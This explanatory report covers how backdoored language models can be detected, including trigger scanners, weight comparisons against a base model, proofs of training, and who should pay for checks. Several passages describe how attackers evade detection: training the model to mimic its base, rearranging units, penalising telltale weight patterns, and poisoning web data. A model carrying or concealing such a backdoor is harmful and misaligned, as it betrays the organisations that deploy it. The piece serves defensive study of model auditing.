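The scanner looks for three signs in step 3. While processing the question, the model pays little attention to the trigger, as if it were handling the two separately. Its answers differ from its usual ones. They also become more predictable, which the scanner measures as lower entropy. Entropy is 2 bits when four next tokens are equally likely and 0 when one token is certain.

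The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. In 41 of them, the trigger made the model repeat a hostile sentence, and the scanner caught 36 (88%). In the other six, it made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, although one came close. Because so few clean models were tested, the result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as 20%. This uncertainty is a much bigger problem for a hub with three million models than for a company checking one.

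Bullwinkel and colleagues don't give a total computing time for their scanner, but it only runs the model and never trains it, so even a full day on a $2-an-hour processor would cost $48. An older scanner, BAIT, takes longer for models with larger vocabularies and didn't finish within 24 hours on the smallest models in the study.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other types of backdoor. The researchers haven't tried the scanner on models that handle images. They also tested only fixed trigger phrases, but an attacker could use a topic or writing style as the trigger.

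The tests may also have favoured the scanner. Half of the examples that taught the hostile sentence contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues assumed throughout that the attacker had used fine-tuning. If a developer instead unknowingly collected 250 poisoned web pages among billions of others, the model might not repeat them as readily.

Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to identify the situation that sets off a known bad behaviour. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases about deployment in a model whose trigger was a deployment tag. None of the phrases set off the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them where to look.

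### Comparing a model with its base

If the base model is public, an investigator can look for what fine-tuning changed. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared several ways of doing this on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's, finds the main directions of change, and translates each into a ranked list of tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of one of the lists.

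This method put a word that identified the backdoor among the first ten tokens it listed in 11 of 12 settings. The researchers knew which word to look for, but an investigator who didn't would have to read the lists and decide which words were suspicious.

An attacker can evade each kind of comparison. Methods that compare the two models' outputs or internal activity on ordinary text failed when the attacker trained the backdoored model to act like its base unless the trigger was present, but methods that compare weights still worked. When the attacker instead rearranged units inside the network, the weight comparisons failed and the others worked. An investigator would therefore do better to use both kinds, although an attacker might combine the two tricks.

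The researchers also trained clean models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrases, but with normal answers. One trigger-finding method ranked the phrase just as high in these clean models. The method had detected that the model responds to the phrase, which isn't enough to show that the phrase triggers harmful behaviour.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a similar comparison that also needs about five clean fine-tuned models. The comparison identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed completely when the attacker penalised the telltale pattern during training, and the backdoor still worked every time. Model size is another obstacle. The paper cites a method that separated poisoned adapters perfectly from clean ones at 1.5 billion weights but scored only 0.65 at 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

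Comparing the lease model with Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B could reveal a backdoor that the firm or the volunteer had added, but not one already in Alibaba's weights, because subtracting the base removes it. Quantization would probably make the comparison harder, since it changes almost every weight.

Checking may also have a theoretical limit. Cryptographers have shown that, if some mathematical problems are as hard as is believed, an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain networks that no efficient test can find, even with full access to the weights. These results assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly. Kaneko argues that poisoning the training data gives an attacker less freedom, because an investigator with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn to recognise from examples.

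### What full retraining would cost

Another approach is to check how the publisher made the model. The most direct way is to repeat the training, which is possible only if the publisher releases the data and code as well as the weights. A few publishers do, including Ai2 with its OLMo models.

DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of processor time, which comes to about $5.6 million at the rental price DeepSeek used, $2 an hour. According to zxsimon, the organisers of the Jane Street puzzle apparently spent 20,000 processor hours planting backdoors in three copies of V3, which would cost $40,000 at the same price. Retraining V3 would therefore cost about 140 times as much as planting all three backdoors. Nobody outside DeepSeek could repeat the training anyway, because the company hasn't published the data.

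Even an exact repeat of the training would almost certainly produce different weights, so a mismatch doesn't show that the publisher lied. The cause is rounding, as with quantization, but here the order of the additions matters too. If a computer rounds to three significant digits after each addition, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 from left to right, but to 1,010 if it adds the fours first. Thousands of processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small differences grow during training.

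### Cheaper proofs of training

With proof-of-learning, the publisher saves checkpoints throughout training and records which data it used between them. A verifier repeats a few stretches of the training and checks whether each one ends close to the next checkpoint. This takes much less computing than full retraining but a lot of storage. A thousand checkpoints of a model the size of Qwen3.8-27B would take up 54 terabytes for the weights alone. Because of rounding, the verifier also has to accept results that are close but not identical, which gives a forger some room. Zingg and colleagues conclude that the method isn't robust enough.

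Verifiable training aims to remove the room for error by making the calculation exactly repeatable. Zingg and colleagues report in their October 2026 assessment that the method has worked for models with about 1 billion weights but isn't yet efficient enough for frontier models. The verifier still needs a lot of computing power.

A zero-knowledge proof moves most of the work to the publisher, who proves mathematically, without revealing the data, that each training step was correct. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) cite a system that needs just under a second per step for a model with 10 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to size, each step for a 27-billion-weight model would take about 45 minutes, and 100,000 steps would take more than eight years. Faster methods may come, and they also cite a 2026 paper that argues such proofs are possible for frontier models.

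In attested training, the publisher trains the model inside a protected part of a processor, which signs a statement of what it ran. The verifier only has to check the statement, but must trust the chip's manufacturer. Zingg and colleagues say this has been shown to be practical only for small models and fine-tuning. The lease firm might therefore be able to use it, but Alibaba probably couldn't.

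Liu and Sharma's system, Training Witnesses, runs a recording program alongside training. At each step the program records a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It also repeats a random sample of steps, 1% in the main tests, to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. The entries form a signed chain, so the publisher can't remove or alter one without detection.

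The verifier needs the chain, the model's starting state and its final weights. Some checks also require the training data. The verifier can check the chain on one core of an ordinary processor, without repeating the training.

The largest model tested had 2.02 billion weights. Recording increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. If recording also made DeepSeek-V3's training take 19% longer, the publisher would pay about $1.1 million extra, but nobody has tested the system on a model nearly that large.

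The chance of catching a dishonest publisher depends on how many steps it falsifies. If the program repeats each step with probability *p* and the publisher falsifies *k* steps, the chance that the repeats alone catch at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1%, that chance is about 95% for 300 false steps and 1% for a single one. In Liu and Sharma's tests, the system almost always caught changes to the data large enough to count as poisoning by the standards of earlier studies.

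The recording program runs on the publisher's own computers. Liu and Sharma protect it by making its code very hard to understand or change, and they acknowledge that relying on this protection is an engineering assumption. The publisher also has to use the system from the first step of training, so it can't help with models that already exist.

None of these methods shows that the training data were harmless. If an honest publisher declares a dataset that contains 250 poisoned pages, the proof will still be valid, but the model may have a backdoor. Zingg and colleagues add that the training data of frontier models are too large to inspect in enough depth, even with automated tools.

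### Who should pay for a check?

If a specialist charged $100 an hour and used $1,000 of computing, a 40-hour week spent checking a model would cost $5,000. In that time, the specialist could run several detectors, follow up suspicious results and test how the model behaves as an agent. Few small firms would pay that much to check a free model.

Popular models have many users who could share the cost of checking them. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month. If one in 1,000 of those downloads represents a separate organisation, more than 3,000 organisations could split the cost.

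| Who checks | Total cost | Cost per organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Every organisation | $15 million | $5,000 |
| The hub, once | $5,000 | $1.67 |
| Two independent bodies, with different methods | $10,000 | $3.33 |

Sharing a check also makes it worthwhile at a lower probability of a backdoor. If a backdoor would cost each organisation $50,000 and the check catches 80% of backdoors, an organisation that pays for its own check breaks even only if at least one model in eight has a backdoor. A shared check could prevent these losses at all 3,000 organisations, so it breaks even if one model in 24,000 has a backdoor.

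A hub can't check every model it hosts this way. Checking all 3.27 million model repositories on Hugging Face at $5,000 each would cost about $16 billion, more than NVIDIA has agreed to pay for the company. Checking the 1.5% of repositories that receive nearly all downloads would cost about $245 million. Checking the 100 most important base models would cost $500,000, plus more for each new version. Microsoft already takes a similar approach to ordinary malware, scanning "high-visibility models" on its Foundry platform.

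Hubs are well placed to check models because they already have the files and can show the result where people download them. But reporting a fault in a popular model would embarrass a company whose models attract users to the hub. An independent body would have more freedom, depending on who funds it. If publishers pay for their own certificates, the certifier has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Users could instead pay through an industry association, or governments could pay, as the US government already does for CAISI's tests.

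People can also come to trust a shared check by default. Most practitioners in Digregorio and colleagues' survey already found a hub with security scanners reassuring. A "checked for backdoors" label would probably reassure people even more, although Microsoft's scanner missed 12% of the simplest kind of backdoor. If the shared check missed a backdoor, all 3,000 organisations would have it, and the label would give each of them a reason not to look for it.

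Having every organisation run the same scanner would help little, because most of them would miss the same backdoors. A second check with a different method would help more. If two methods each miss 12% of backdoors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss about 1.4%. In practice the mistakes would overlap somewhat, especially if attackers tested their models against both methods before publishing.

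People could better judge how far to trust a certificate if it gave the hash of the exact files, listed the tests and had an expiry date. Researchers could also submit models with secret backdoors from time to time and publish how many the certifier caught. Like a signature, a certificate still wouldn't cover later fine-tuning or quantization.

### What official guidance and law ask for

US guidance recommends checking models obtained from outside an organisation, but it is mostly voluntary. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, published by the National Security Agency and its partners in April 2024, advises organisations to inspect imported models in a secure environment before using them, and to scan them for malicious code. In July 2024 the standards agency NIST advised developers to verify where a model came from and test it thoroughly before use. NIST's more general AI risk management framework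 also recommends monitoring pre-trained models once they are in use.

The European Union's AI Act goes further for uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Suppliers of these systems will have to take measures, where appropriate, against attacks that tamper with pre-trained components. Companies that use the systems will have to follow the supplier's instructions, arrange human oversight and monitor the systems. These duties don't apply yet, and they probably wouldn't cover a firm that uses a model to read its own leases.

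None of these documents names a particular backdoor test or sets a minimum detection rate. A company could probably follow most of the US advice by running a malware scan, a signature check and a set of benchmarks, but these would be unlikely to find a backdoor in the weights.
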